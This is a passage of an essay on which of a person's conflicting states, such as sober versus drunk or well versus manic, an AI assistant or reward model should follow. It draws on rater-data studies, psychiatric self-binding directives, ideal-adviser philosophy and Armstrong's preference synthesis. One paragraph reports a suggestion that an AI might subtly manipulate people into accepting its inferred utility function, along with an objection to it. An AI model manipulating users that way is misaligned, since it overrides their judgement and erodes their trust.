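The cheapest remedy is to ask some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Adding reworded versions of some items would raise the overhead to 15% to 25%. A full study would ask raters to repeat at least a fifth of the items after a week or two and interview some raters about their reasons, which would increase costs by at least half.

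Repeated questions reveal the effect of a rater's state only if that state changes between repeats. A rater who is exhausted throughout a session may answer every repeated question consistently, and a developer might take her for an especially reliable judge. Developers should therefore repeat some questions while the rater is in the same state and others after her state has changed, as in the proposed test for drinkers. If raters contradict themselves equally often in both cases, the contradictions are probably due to noise or non-attitudes.

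Developers could then exclude inconsistent raters or give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve reward models, and it could make them worse. In the example of the three replies, B came first when raters wavered between replies of nearly equal worth. Excluding everyone who wavered would put A first again. For greetings and other trivial content, developers may do better to ask only whether a response is acceptable, or to let raters say they are unsure.

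To match repeats with states, developers need to log the conditions of each session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating strain from the length of a session, the gaps between judgements and the share of recent prompts about distressing subjects. This is easy if a company already records the times and order of the prompts, but it measures strain only indirectly. Judgements might change late in a shift because raters are tired, or because the prompts or instructions have changed. Experiments that randomly assign some raters to stressful conditions would give clearer evidence, but they need ethical review because they could harm people with a history of trauma. Asking raters how they feel would be simpler, although they may not want their employer to know.

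A company could instead try to prevent strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on disturbing content could improve the data as well as raters' lives. The case for treating workers better doesn't depend on improving the data. Preventing strain among raters also wouldn't solve the problem for distressed users. If all the labels in the example came from rested raters, the reward model would still put A first.

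Developers could also change the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional* reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. With enough information about the strength of raters' preferences, such a model could learn that A and C are each worth a lot to some raters and nothing to others, while B is worth nearly that much to everyone. A cautious developer could then choose B. But a wide range would not show whether the differences came from different people, from the same people in different states, or from people with no opinion.

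A *state-conditioned* reward model would learn a separate score for each response in each recorded state. In the example, it would rank A first for rested raters and C first for distressed ones. This takes more data, because labels from one state are less useful for predicting preferences in the others. If developers recorded five yes-or-no conditions, 10,000 labels would average about 300 for each of the 32 combinations. Developers could reduce this problem by assuming that most preferences stay the same across states, but they would have to check that assumption.

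The system would also need to know the user's state and how to act on it. A distressed user may want C now and say the next day, when she is rested, that A would have been better. A state-conditioned model could predict both judgements correctly, but the developer would still have to decide which reply the system should give her.

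## Self-binding directives: people who choose which of their states decides

A developer who has to choose between a user's distressed judgement and her rested one could ask her which to follow. Since the 1970s, psychiatrists and lawyers have debated a formal way of asking this, the *self-binding directive*, in which a person consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). Some people call it a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Much of the discussion concerns bipolar disorder, because people with it have repeated episodes of mania (abnormally high mood and energy) or depression and usually recover in between.

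### From drafting to review

Suppose a woman has been in hospital twice with mania. Both times she hardly slept, gave away her savings and refused medication because she had never felt better, and she regretted it afterwards. While she is well, she writes a directive with her psychiatrist. Under it, if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and starts giving money away, she is to go into hospital and take a particular drug for up to three weeks, even if she objects.

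She must have *decision-making capacity* when she signs, and the directive is normally meant to apply only when she has lost it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. An unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks capacity. When the warning signs appear, a clinician therefore has to assess whether she can still decide about treatment. She might be able to recite the drug's side effects but not to weigh them, because nothing will convince her that she is ill.

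If she lacks capacity and refuses the drug, the clinicians follow the directive and treat her anyway, provided the law allows it. After she recovers, she can look back at what happened and change the directive. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles about these directives. According to King's College London, they want pilot projects to include an independent review and safeguards for consent, drafting and the assessment of capacity.

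It is hard to decide when the directive should take effect. She wrote it so that treatment would start before she gave away her savings, but on the fourth night she may still have capacity. If she does, treating her then would overrule someone who can still decide for herself, but waiting may leave it too late. Some researchers would let the directive apply whether or not she has capacity. Others would make risk the trigger, or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

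### What people with bipolar disorder think

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the answers of 932 people who reported a diagnosis. One question asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that she wants her advance care plan respected even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. Of these respondents, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) said neither yes nor no, and 90 (10%) said no.

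Gergel and colleagues studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 who endorsed such directives, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell". Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide (13%) or greater autonomy and control (8%).

Of the 65 who rejected the idea, about half had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the plan. Forty per cent said their thinking during an episode could be valid, and the same share thought overruling it would violate their rights or show them too little respect. One respondent enjoyed being manic and got important things done in that state, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

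Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers, and those already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The question began by saying that some people think the idea is good. It also did not mention compulsory treatment, so someone whose plan was to stay at home could have answered yes. But people who had experienced compulsion also supported the idea. Of the 193 respondents who reported having been detained, 165 (85%) endorsed it, compared with about 80% of the rest.

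The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants governments to abolish involuntary treatment and considers it discriminatory to deny people legal powers because they lack capacity. It also supports everyone's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues point out that many patients want to use that right to arrange their own involuntary treatment.

### The law in the Netherlands, England and Wales

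The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020 (van Melle, 2023). The patient draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. It sets out which forms of compulsory care clinicians may use, for how long and in what circumstances, and whom they may contact (Fivoor, 2020). Patients can use it to get the form of compulsory care they mind least, according to *Zelfbindingsverklaring Wvggz*, a leaflet from the mental health provider GGZ Oost Brabant.

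The directive works within the general rules on compulsory care. Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* explains that a judge can authorise the care, or a mayor can order it in a crisis. The care must be effective, proportionate and the only way to remove a serious harm.

England and Wales have no equivalent. The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which Parliament passed in December 2025, introduces the *advance choice document*, a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about future admission or treatment. She makes it while she has capacity, and it applies if she later loses capacity. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents and help people write them. The Royal College of Psychiatrists notes that this falls short of the statutory right a parliamentary committee recommended (*Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives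 Royal Assent*, 2026).

Clinicians will have to consider the document, but they will not have to follow it. According to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, they will have to give a reason if they do not. The woman with mania could not make her early detention lawful by asking for it, because the new Act requires a risk of serious harm.

A refusal of treatment that a patient makes in advance, while well, will carry more weight than a request for it. If a detained patient lacks capacity and has made a valid advance decision against a medicine, clinicians will generally need a second doctor's certificate and a "compelling reason" to give it to her. They will have such a reason if no appropriate alternative exists, or if she has refused every alternative too.

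These provisions did not come into force when the Act passed. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* explains that the parts that took effect in February 2026 mainly concern offenders and conditional discharge. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* reports that the April regulations brought only two more sections into force, on human rights in private care and on notifying incidents. In July, Dalley, Woods and Crackett, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, still expected the Act to be implemented in phases over ten years.

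### Schelling's question

In March 1982, Thomas Schelling gave two lectures on people who try to control their own later behaviour. He said the proposal for binding psychiatric contracts was in some ways "the epitome of our subject". In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) considered someone who asks us now to frustrate her wishes later, and asked, "how do we decide which side we are on?"

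He meant cases like a traveller who expects to want to watch a late film and asks for a hotel room without a television so that she can't, rather than ordinary changes of mood, which people can plan for as they do when they buy a coat in July.

Schelling's main example was Captain Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith is about to sear the stump with a hot iron. Ahab begs him not to, but three sailors hold him down. Schelling expected his audience to side with the sailors, as he did, but he found it hard to say why.

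One possible ground for following the earlier choice is that the person has since lost capacity. Schelling described someone who won't get out of bed as his usual self "with something subtracted", and most supporters in the survey thought of their illness in a similar way. This ground doesn't require us to call one set of values better than another, because a person who cannot take in the facts cannot apply any values to them properly. But Ahab knew what would happen to an untreated wound, and he was lucid until the iron touched him. He would probably have passed a capacity test, so if the sailors were right, they need another justification. The woman who wants a third drink at nine o'clock would probably pass too, as would most people who are merely hungry, tired or stressed.

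Duration does not supply that justification, even though Ahab's pain will be short and the life he gains may be long, because a state does not gain authority by lasting longer. If a woman is depressed and wants to die for eight months of the year, the length of her depression does not give that wish more authority than her wish to live in the other four. Schelling wondered how many later selves would have to repeat a child's plea to die before the adults "count a quorum".

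Ahab may also be grateful later. Schelling at first found this persuasive, then doubted it, because we can be grateful to someone who has hurt another person to save us. He imagined recovering from such an operation, thanking the people who held him down, and then hearing that his other leg needed the same treatment. If fear of a second operation would make him take back his thanks, his thanks may have shown only that he was no longer facing the pain.

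Finally, we might side with whichever judgement avoids more harm. This argument is strong when a patient may kill herself, and Gergel and colleagues quote an estimate that 15–20% of people with bipolar disorder die by suicide. But people in different states can disagree about what counts as harm. The respondent who enjoyed being manic would count losing that state as a harm, while a psychiatrist might call it a recovery. Schelling doubted that anyone can compare the utilities of one person's selves, and could not say whether an hour of extreme pain was worth the rest of a life. Harm to others is easier to assess, but it would justify restraining someone whichever state expressed her values, so we can't use it to decide which state does.

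In severe mania, all four grounds often support the same side, because the patient lacks capacity, will recover, may be grateful and is in danger. The grounds can conflict when someone is only slightly manic or has been depressed for most of her life.

### What a ranking of one's own states adds

A further reason to overrule the patient is that she asked for this in her directive. Her choices show that she takes medication when she is well and refuses it when she is manic. In the directive, she also says which of these choices she wants to prevail, which a record of the choices alone could not establish.

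It can do this without settling how many evaluators she has. Most supporters in the survey described errors in their thinking, which fits the one-evaluator view. One respondent instead described being "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions" in depression or mania. That sounds more like a second evaluator, but this respondent still wanted doctors to follow the plan.

However, people make this ranking while they are in one of the states they are ranking. The respondent who did not want anyone to listen during an episode also said that when suicidal thoughts return, "I am convinced they are my true desires". That person seems to give authority to the judgement of whichever state they are in. The survey probably collected answers from most people only when they were well, since few would complete a questionnaire about care planning during a severe episode.

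Schelling worried that "the wrong self gets the jump" and uses the law to protect its own power. For example, a manic woman might sign a directive forbidding anyone to give her sedatives. Requiring signers to have decision-making capacity would usually prevent this. But then the capacity test determines which of her rankings counts, so that ranking cannot independently justify the test.

### Endorsement before and after an episode

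Supporters can reply that many people endorse their treatment both before and after an episode. This is better evidence than a single endorsement, because the woman may misjudge beforehand how mania or compulsory treatment will feel. Afterwards she has experienced both and can withdraw the directive if she thinks it was a mistake.

The second endorsement's value as evidence depends on how readily people would withdraw their directives after harmful treatment. Suppose 90% of patients whom the treatment helped would renew their directives, and 60% of those it harmed. A renewal then multiplies the odds that the treatment helped by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If well people always renewed, whatever had happened, the ratio would be 1 and a renewal would not be evidence that the treatment had helped. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought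 their involuntary treatment was justified.

Both endorsements still come from the same state. As with the women who preferred to avoid anaesthesia before and after labour, two matching answers may contain the same mistake. It would help to know what the person says during the episode about which judgement should decide:

| Before | During | After | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | Well | She accepts the same authority in both states |
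| Well | Ill | Well | She favours whichever state she is in |
| Well | Ill | Ill | The episode has changed her mind, so she should reconsider the directive |

The second pattern is the hardest to resolve, because which endorsements count as "before and after" depends on where we start. Schelling described a patient who begs to die at night and is relieved at midday that nobody listened. The patient wants to live on the days before and after each night, but also wants to die on the nights before and after each day. Similarly, the drinker is sober before and after each Thursday evening, but she also wants a third drink on two successive Thursdays, with a sober week in between. So two endorsements from one state cannot outweigh two from the other unless we have another reason to trust the first state more.

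Sometimes a person cannot endorse her directive afterwards. If she asks doctors to let her die despite any later pleas, and they do, she cannot tell them whether they were right. Someone with advancing dementia may never return to the state in which she wrote her instructions. Outside pressure can also lead a person to endorse a directive both before and after an episode. One survey respondent rejected self-binding directives partly because of a controlling family, who might press for the same answer both times. Schelling feared that employers and parole boards would demand "voluntary" restrictions if the law made them available.

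The endorsement would be stronger if the person also gave it while in the state that the directive overrules, just as the drinker might say at nine that her sober judgement should decide. Early in an episode, a clinician could show the woman her directive and ask whether it should still apply, even though she now refuses the drug. If she says no, her earlier endorsement alone cannot settle the matter, and the clinicians must rely on her loss of capacity or the danger she is in.

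## Proposals to trust an idealised version of the person

A woman who writes a self-binding directive chooses between states she has been in, and she is in one of them when she chooses. Philosophers have often suggested relying instead on what she would want if she were fully informed, calm and reflective, whether or not she has ever been all three. Captain Ahab's sailors might justify holding him down by saying that he would want them to if he could think clearly about both the hot iron and the untreated wound.

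People reason like this whenever they give advice, but some philosophers make a stronger claim. They hold that an outcome is good for a person if, and because, she would favour it after idealisation. On these theories, if the two-drink evening is better for the drinker, it is better because her idealised self would favour it, not because of some separate fact. A referee, by contrast, judges a separate fact. A better view helps him decide whether a ball crossed the line, but his decision doesn't change whether it did.

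### Advisers who know more

In 1986 Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, even though Lonnie has no desire for them.

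Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his view, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. That self has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a more coherent set of desires. Smith expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances, whereas Railton allowed that different things are good for different people.

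In both theories, the standard is what the adviser would want for the actual person, which may differ from what the adviser would do herself. Smith discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would lose his temper if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave. Similarly, the drinker's idealised self could go to the bar and easily stop at two drinks, but she might advise the actual woman to speak to the barman first.

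### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there. The diamond is in box B, so an AI designed to help Fred would give him box B.

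Yudkowsky also described three ways in which an extrapolation can go badly. Its result may be hard to explain to the present person ("distance"), unpredictable ("spread") or self-contradictory ("muddle"). For example, a person's volition is muddled if she would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one.

The drinker's volition may be muddled in this way. At six she wishes she were someone who leaves on time, and at nine she wishes she were less cautious, so extrapolating towards the person she wishes she were could give two different results. Yudkowsky's AI would avoid acting on either unless they later converged. That is sensible for an AI that might reshape the world, but the assistant on her phone still has to choose between calling the taxi and ordering the drink.

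### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who devised the two-button agent, proposed a more modest method. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that an AI would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, while people would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the way of combining the results. The method produces a single utility function for one person at or around one time. It would correct the person's factual mistakes, but a selfish person would still have a selfish utility function, because Armstrong did not want the function to describe a philosophical ideal.

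The AI first looks for *partial preferences*. In a partial preference, the person imagines two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor, and prefers one to the other. Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly she holds it. She has few of these comparisons in mind at once, so the AI estimates how she would respond to short questions. The questions are short because long discussions could create preferences she did not have before.

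Partial preferences are part of a person's thinking, so they provide evidence that her behaviour alone cannot. Armstrong accepted that calling them her preferences is still a normative assumption.

Next, the AI groups similar comparisons and extends them to unfamiliar situations. A fear of being mugged in one alley, for example, might become a general aversion to violence. The AI then adds the preferences together according to their weights.

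People also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. In Armstrong's method, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, the AI sorts preferences by level and works down from the top, updating its procedure after each level. A person's views about how the AI should combine her preferences can change the method.

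*Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and also has preferences about what is on its conveyor belt. A meta-preference that only the bins should matter reduces the weights of the conveyor belt preferences to zero, even though they affected the robot's utility more than the meta-preference's own weight would suggest. Weights cannot fall below zero, so a meta-preference can remove a desire but not turn it into an aversion.

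Suppose the AI finds that the drinker has a sober preference for stopping at two drinks, with a weight of 5, and a drunk preference for a third, with a weight of 6. At six she also wishes that her drunk preferences counted for less, and this wish has a weight of 3. At nine she wishes that her sober plans counted for less, with a weight of 4. The result depends on which of these wishes the AI includes:

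| Meta-preferences included | Stopping | Third drink | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | Third drink |
| Sober wish only | 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Stopping |
| Sober and drunk wishes | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 − 3 = 3 | Third drink |

Her sober wishes about her drunk wishes can therefore change the outcome, but so can her drunk wishes about her sober ones. The AI could look for a third level of preferences to resolve the conflict, but her sober and drunk preferences may conflict at that level too.

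*Learning (meta-)preferences* uses a simpler rule. Higher-order preferences override all lower ones, and something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it a bias. If the AI applied this rule at six, even a weak wish to ignore her drunk preferences would remove them completely. The paper acknowledges that the rule may be too strong, since someone may want to procrastinate less, but not if she would also lose her imagination.

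How the AI groups her answers also matters, and it has to decide this before it can calculate anything. In the example, it treated the sober and drunk preferences as separate, but it could instead treat them as varying answers to one question. Her preference for the third drink would then have a weight of −5 at six and 6 at nine. If the AI asks equally often at both hours, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 5.5. The sorting robot has a further meta-preference that would reduce each weight by its standard deviation, to penalise uncertainty. Applying this to the drinker would remove her preference altogether. Grouping her answers assumes that she has one evaluator whose answers are noisy, while separating them leaves room for two.

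The proposal also has to specify the time from which it takes a person's preferences. Armstrong considered averaging over a period, but warned that a short period gives momentary urges too much influence and a long one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. For the drinker, "around one time" could mean six o'clock, the whole evening or the whole week.

An earlier version of the method, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, also uses predictions about the person's future. Its example is a person who likes bacon but wants to be slim. He currently sees himself as disciplined, but the AI predicts that he will find dieting unpleasant, give it up and come to accept his weaknesses, so it gives slimness a low weight now. By the same reasoning, the AI might discount the drinker's plan to stop because she abandons it by nine. But she returns to the plan every Friday, so the AI's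 prediction would depend on which hours it considered.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the final step, in which the AI produces a utility function. It argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of people's values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. If this is true of the drinker's friendships and her work, the weights of 5 and 6 are not comparable, and both totals are meaningless. Armstrong preferred a utility function mainly for the practical reason that other kinds of preference seem more likely to change when an agent can modify itself.

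People may also reject the result simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggested involving them in the process, and also that, if the utility function was safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Also, if the AI changes a person's preferences to match its utility function, her later agreement is not evidence that the function was right.

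### Whether one mind can compare every experience

In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody could be as well informed as an ideal adviser would have to be. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. To judge which of several lives is best for a person, an adviser must know what each is like for someone living it.
2. Some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, someone who has lived in many societies cannot know from the inside what life is like for an Amish person who knows no other.
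3. So no adviser can hold all the relevant experiences in mind together and compare them.

If the adviser tries the lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones, they will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets them, she cannot compare the lives until her memories return, and her point of view at that time will affect how she judges them.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people need certain traits to appreciate certain experiences. Giving someone the traits needed to appreciate every possible life might change her so much that she would have no reason to accept the changed person's view as her own.

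The drinker's case shows that the difficulty can arise with only two evenings. An adviser who vividly feels the attraction of a third drink may no longer be calm. A calm adviser does not feel that attraction, and remembering it may not be enough, given Nordgren's evidence that rested people underestimate the influence of past tiredness.

Defenders might reply that the adviser can know how strong a desire is without feeling it. She could learn from records, as a doctor learns about pain from many patients. This reply seems right for predictions, and it weakens the first premise when a choice is small and familiar. But it may not be enough, because an adviser could know that the buprenorphine patients put a higher price on the same future dose when craving than when satisfied, and still have to decide which price reflects what the dose was worth to them.

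### Reflection in a different order

Even if one mind could learn everything, its conclusions might depend on the order in which it learned. Suppose the drinker starts undecided, at 0, and considers an argument for stopping, worth +2, and an argument for a third drink, worth −2. She gives an argument half its weight if it opposes the view she currently holds. If she hears the argument for stopping first, she moves to +2 and then to +1, so she favours stopping. If she hears it second, she has the same information but ends at −1 and favours the third drink.

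Giving opposing arguments half weight counts as a bias, which idealisation should remove, only if each argument has a correct weight that does not depend on the listener. These theories cannot easily use such an independent standard to decide which attitudes she should form, because they hold that her idealised attitudes determine what is good for her.

The slimness example has a similar problem. The AI considers how a person with no view about liposuction would form one. He will oppose it if he first hears about it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if he first hears about it as a way for efficient people to improve themselves. The proposal is to average over futures in which he forms his views naturally, without undue influence from the AI. But the average depends on which futures count as natural, and the proposal leaves that definition for later work.

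Another reply is to rely only on conclusions that many idealised versions of a person share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sceptical of giving idealised selves final authority, accepts that this can rule out a lot. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if the selves disagree about much else. Likewise, nearly all idealised versions of the drinker might oppose driving home after eight drinks. This reply works best for extreme options. The third drink is harder because sensible versions of her could disagree about it.

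### Why calm, and why obey?

Descriptions of the ideal adviser usually require her to be calm, or at least free from strong emotion, as well as informed. But the judgements people make when calm are among those in dispute. If a person judges by different standards when calm and when excited, choosing a calm adviser gives the calm standards authority in advance, much as Mill's word "calmly" excluded the drinker's judgement at nine.

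A defender might say that calm people take in facts better. That is often a good reason to prefer calm advice from real people, but it doesn't apply to an ideal adviser, who already has all the facts and reasons without error. If calmness still changes her verdict, it must do so by changing how she weighs the facts.

In 2005 David Enoch asked a more general question, about why idealisation should give someone's attitudes any authority. His argument can be put like this:

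1. We normally trust judges in better conditions because those conditions help them detect something that does not depend on their judgement. Someone with an accurate watch and good eyesight is a better judge of the time.
2. On an ideal-adviser theory, nothing independent of the adviser's attitudes determines what is good for a person.
3. So defenders of the theory cannot justify idealisation by saying that it makes the adviser more accurate.

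If a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, defenders of idealisation need to explain why her actual attitudes aren't enough. They could say that idealisation gives more plausible results, but Enoch thought this justification was ad hoc.

Sobel, who accepts that what is good for someone depends on her attitudes, replied that a person's attitudes concern options as they really are. Lonnie wants the milk because he thinks it will comfort him. Learning what it will do lets him form an attitude to the real drink instead of an imagined one. This is a good reason to idealise a person's information, but it does not justify making the person calmer, more sympathetic or different in any other way that goes beyond understanding the options.

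Other philosophers idealise the procedure and leave the person's character as it is. In *reflective equilibrium*, a method that John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The drinker might believe that she should never spoil a working day for an evening's pleasure, but also that she was right to stay late at her sister's wedding. She could resolve the conflict by allowing exceptions to her principle. This can make her sober views more consistent, but at nine she could follow the same procedure from different judgements and reach a different equilibrium.

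She could instead choose the procedure herself. If she chooses by her actual preferences, she may disagree with herself about those too, and the chosen procedure cannot be used to criticise them. If she chooses by what she would prefer after idealisation, the account is circular. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the process that produced her does not help much, because a brainwashed person might also approve of the brainwashing.

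### Removing errors or choosing between evaluators

On the one-evaluator view, idealisation corrects errors in a person's judgement. Suppose a two-drink evening is worth 10 to a drinker and a three-drink evening is worth 8. At six she rates both correctly, but at nine she rates the three-drink evening 11. Giving her the facts should lower that rating to 8, so that at both hours she prefers to stop at two drinks. An adviser who corrected her mistake would be serving a preference she already had.

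Circular preferences are similar if they come from confusion. Someone who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York might keep paying to swap one holiday for another. If she noticed this and settled on a ranking, idealisation would have helped her, although the facts alone may not determine which of the three preferences she should give up.

Now suppose the drinker has two evaluators, so her sober and drunk rankings of the two evenings stay opposed even with full information. An idealiser can choose either ranking or produce a new one. For example, after long reflection she might decide that drinking matters to her only as a way of supporting her friends, a standard neither evaluator used. By that standard, she should stay for a third drink when a friend is unhappy and otherwise leave.

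She may be glad to have discovered the new standard, but if both evaluators were consistent and informed, the idealiser cannot call it a correction of either. It would have more authority if she accepted it at both six and nine. Otherwise, an assistant that acted on it would be following a third evaluator that has never controlled her choices.

### Treating the idealised self as an adviser

Carlsmith thinks the problems with idealisation are serious if we expect it to provide a final standard of value. He still holds that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to the conclusions of hypothetical selves.

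To show why deference might have limits, Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Given a choice between a world of happy puppies and a world filled with complicated patterns of light, this self wants the patterns, which compute something he cannot explain to the present Carlsmith. By assumption, Carlsmith would share this preference if he went through the process that produced this self. He still doubts that this settles which world he should choose now, because the process might have given him insight or simply changed his values.

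Adding more checks does not remove the doubt. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He could always ask for more copies, more time or another layer of checking. Because there is no independent truth for the copies to approach, he cannot justify stopping at any particular amount by saying that it makes them accurate.

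He therefore treats idealised selves as possible advisers. If a version of him who had seen many other lives advised against something, he would take that very seriously. If he learned that his idealised self would be cruel, he could reject that self and the parts of him that led to it. He thinks a person at some point has to make a choice that partly creates her values instead of discovering them.

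On this approach, the idealised self's choices can still be evidence that the person is mistaken. Suppose the drinker's better-informed versions all decline the third drink as soon as they learn how badly she sleeps afterwards. This suggests that her judgement at nine rests on a mistake about sleep. If some versions decline it only after months of training in self-discipline, that is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the training may have changed her standards. An assistant could tell her about both results without claiming that either defines what is good for her.

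How much the drinker should defer to an idealised version of herself may depend on how settled her values are. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that someone with few firm convictions has a lot to gain from open-ended reflection, while someone with firm convictions may lose something she cares about. The drinker might therefore welcome advice on how to balance friendship and work but refuse a process that could make her indifferent to her friends.

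Carlsmith's position is more convincing than the claim that idealisation always reveals a person's true values, because it does not require reflection to converge. But it is less useful when the person's states disagree about whether to take the advice. If the choice is left to the drinker, for example, her assistant still does not know whether to follow the answer she gives at six or the one she gives at nine.

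### Advice from an aspirational self

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers a personalised, conversational AI advisor. It would use interviews and other data to model both the user as she is and her *aspirational self*, the person she wants to become. It would then suggest actions that bring her closer to that self. Unlike a fully informed, idealised version of the user, the aspirational self can be vague, unrealistic or inconsistent, and it changes over time.

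Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that she doesn't. Lang gives three possible explanations: the advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may be mistaken about herself or making excuses for weakness of will. Always accepting her latest statement may encourage excuses, but always holding her to her original values may stop her from changing. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*.

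He draws on Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will. She distinguishes desires that merely compete, as when someone has time for only a concert or a hike, from desires that directly oppose each other. A person with directly opposed desires has to be "two valuers at once", and deliberation cannot decide between them. Usually one perspective is dominant: the person endorses it when deliberating, but the other still moves them to act. This resembles the several-evaluators view, except that Callard's two perspectives can be present together and need not alternate with the person's state.

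Lang proposes that the advisor support the dominant perspective by default but let the user challenge it. The other perspective may develop into a better one. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong. An advisor that held him to his considered judgement would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang proposes that the advisor and user reason together to tell the cases apart. The advisor might ask the user what she felt when it gave its advice, whether she used to hold the value she now rejects, and whether she has met similar demands before. If she feels that she has betrayed herself, this suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from an old aspiration suggests that her values have changed. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained a change seems, the more justification the advisor should expect. The advisor needs reason to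 believe that she really holds the new value, but does not have to approve of it. Lang does not report any tests of this proposed design with users.

These questions could help the drinker's assistant judge whether she still accepts her sober plan. If she says at nine that she is letting herself down, that is some evidence that she does, whereas saying that the plan no longer seems like hers is some evidence that she doesn't. But because her change of mind is abrupt, the assistant would demand more justification for it, which she may find hard to give after two drinks.

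Lang says that when the evidence is unclear, the advisor should wait for more before changing its models. This favours the state in which the user first described herself. If the drinker set up her assistant on a Sunday morning, it would keep her Sunday aspirations after an unresolved argument at nine. The assistant could interview her at both times from the start, but it might then record two aspirational selves, one who goes home after two drinks and one who stays.

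## Proposals that give no single state authority

An assistant that has recorded what a person wants when sober and when drunk could follow a rule of acting only where the two agree. In the fifth century BC, Herodotus wrote in *Histories* that the Persians made decisions this way. They debated their gravest matters drunk. The next day, when they were sober, the master of the house put their conclusion to them again, and they acted on it only if they still approved. If they had first discussed a matter sober, they settled it drunk. McLaverty-Head, a contributor to *Classical Wisdom*, counts the story among Herodotus's stereotypes about Persian wine drinking, so it is weak evidence of what the Persians did, but the rule can still be assessed on its merits.

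On the one-evaluator view, the second session is a check on the first. Suppose the Persians approve 20% of bad plans and 80% of good plans, whether they are drunk or sober, and their mistakes in the two states are unrelated. Requiring approval in both sessions would reduce the share of bad plans that pass to 4%, but it would also reduce the share of good plans that pass to 64%. On the several-evaluators view, the rule gives each evaluator a veto, and people can use it without knowing which view is right.

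The rule favours leaving things as they are. The drinker's drunk judgement blocks a proposal that she go home at nine, and her sober judgement blocks a proposal that she have a third drink. What she does therefore depends on whether going home or having another drink is treated as the default.

### Options that people never reject

Economists have a version of the rule that compares options without a default. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel call *x* better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions of choice.

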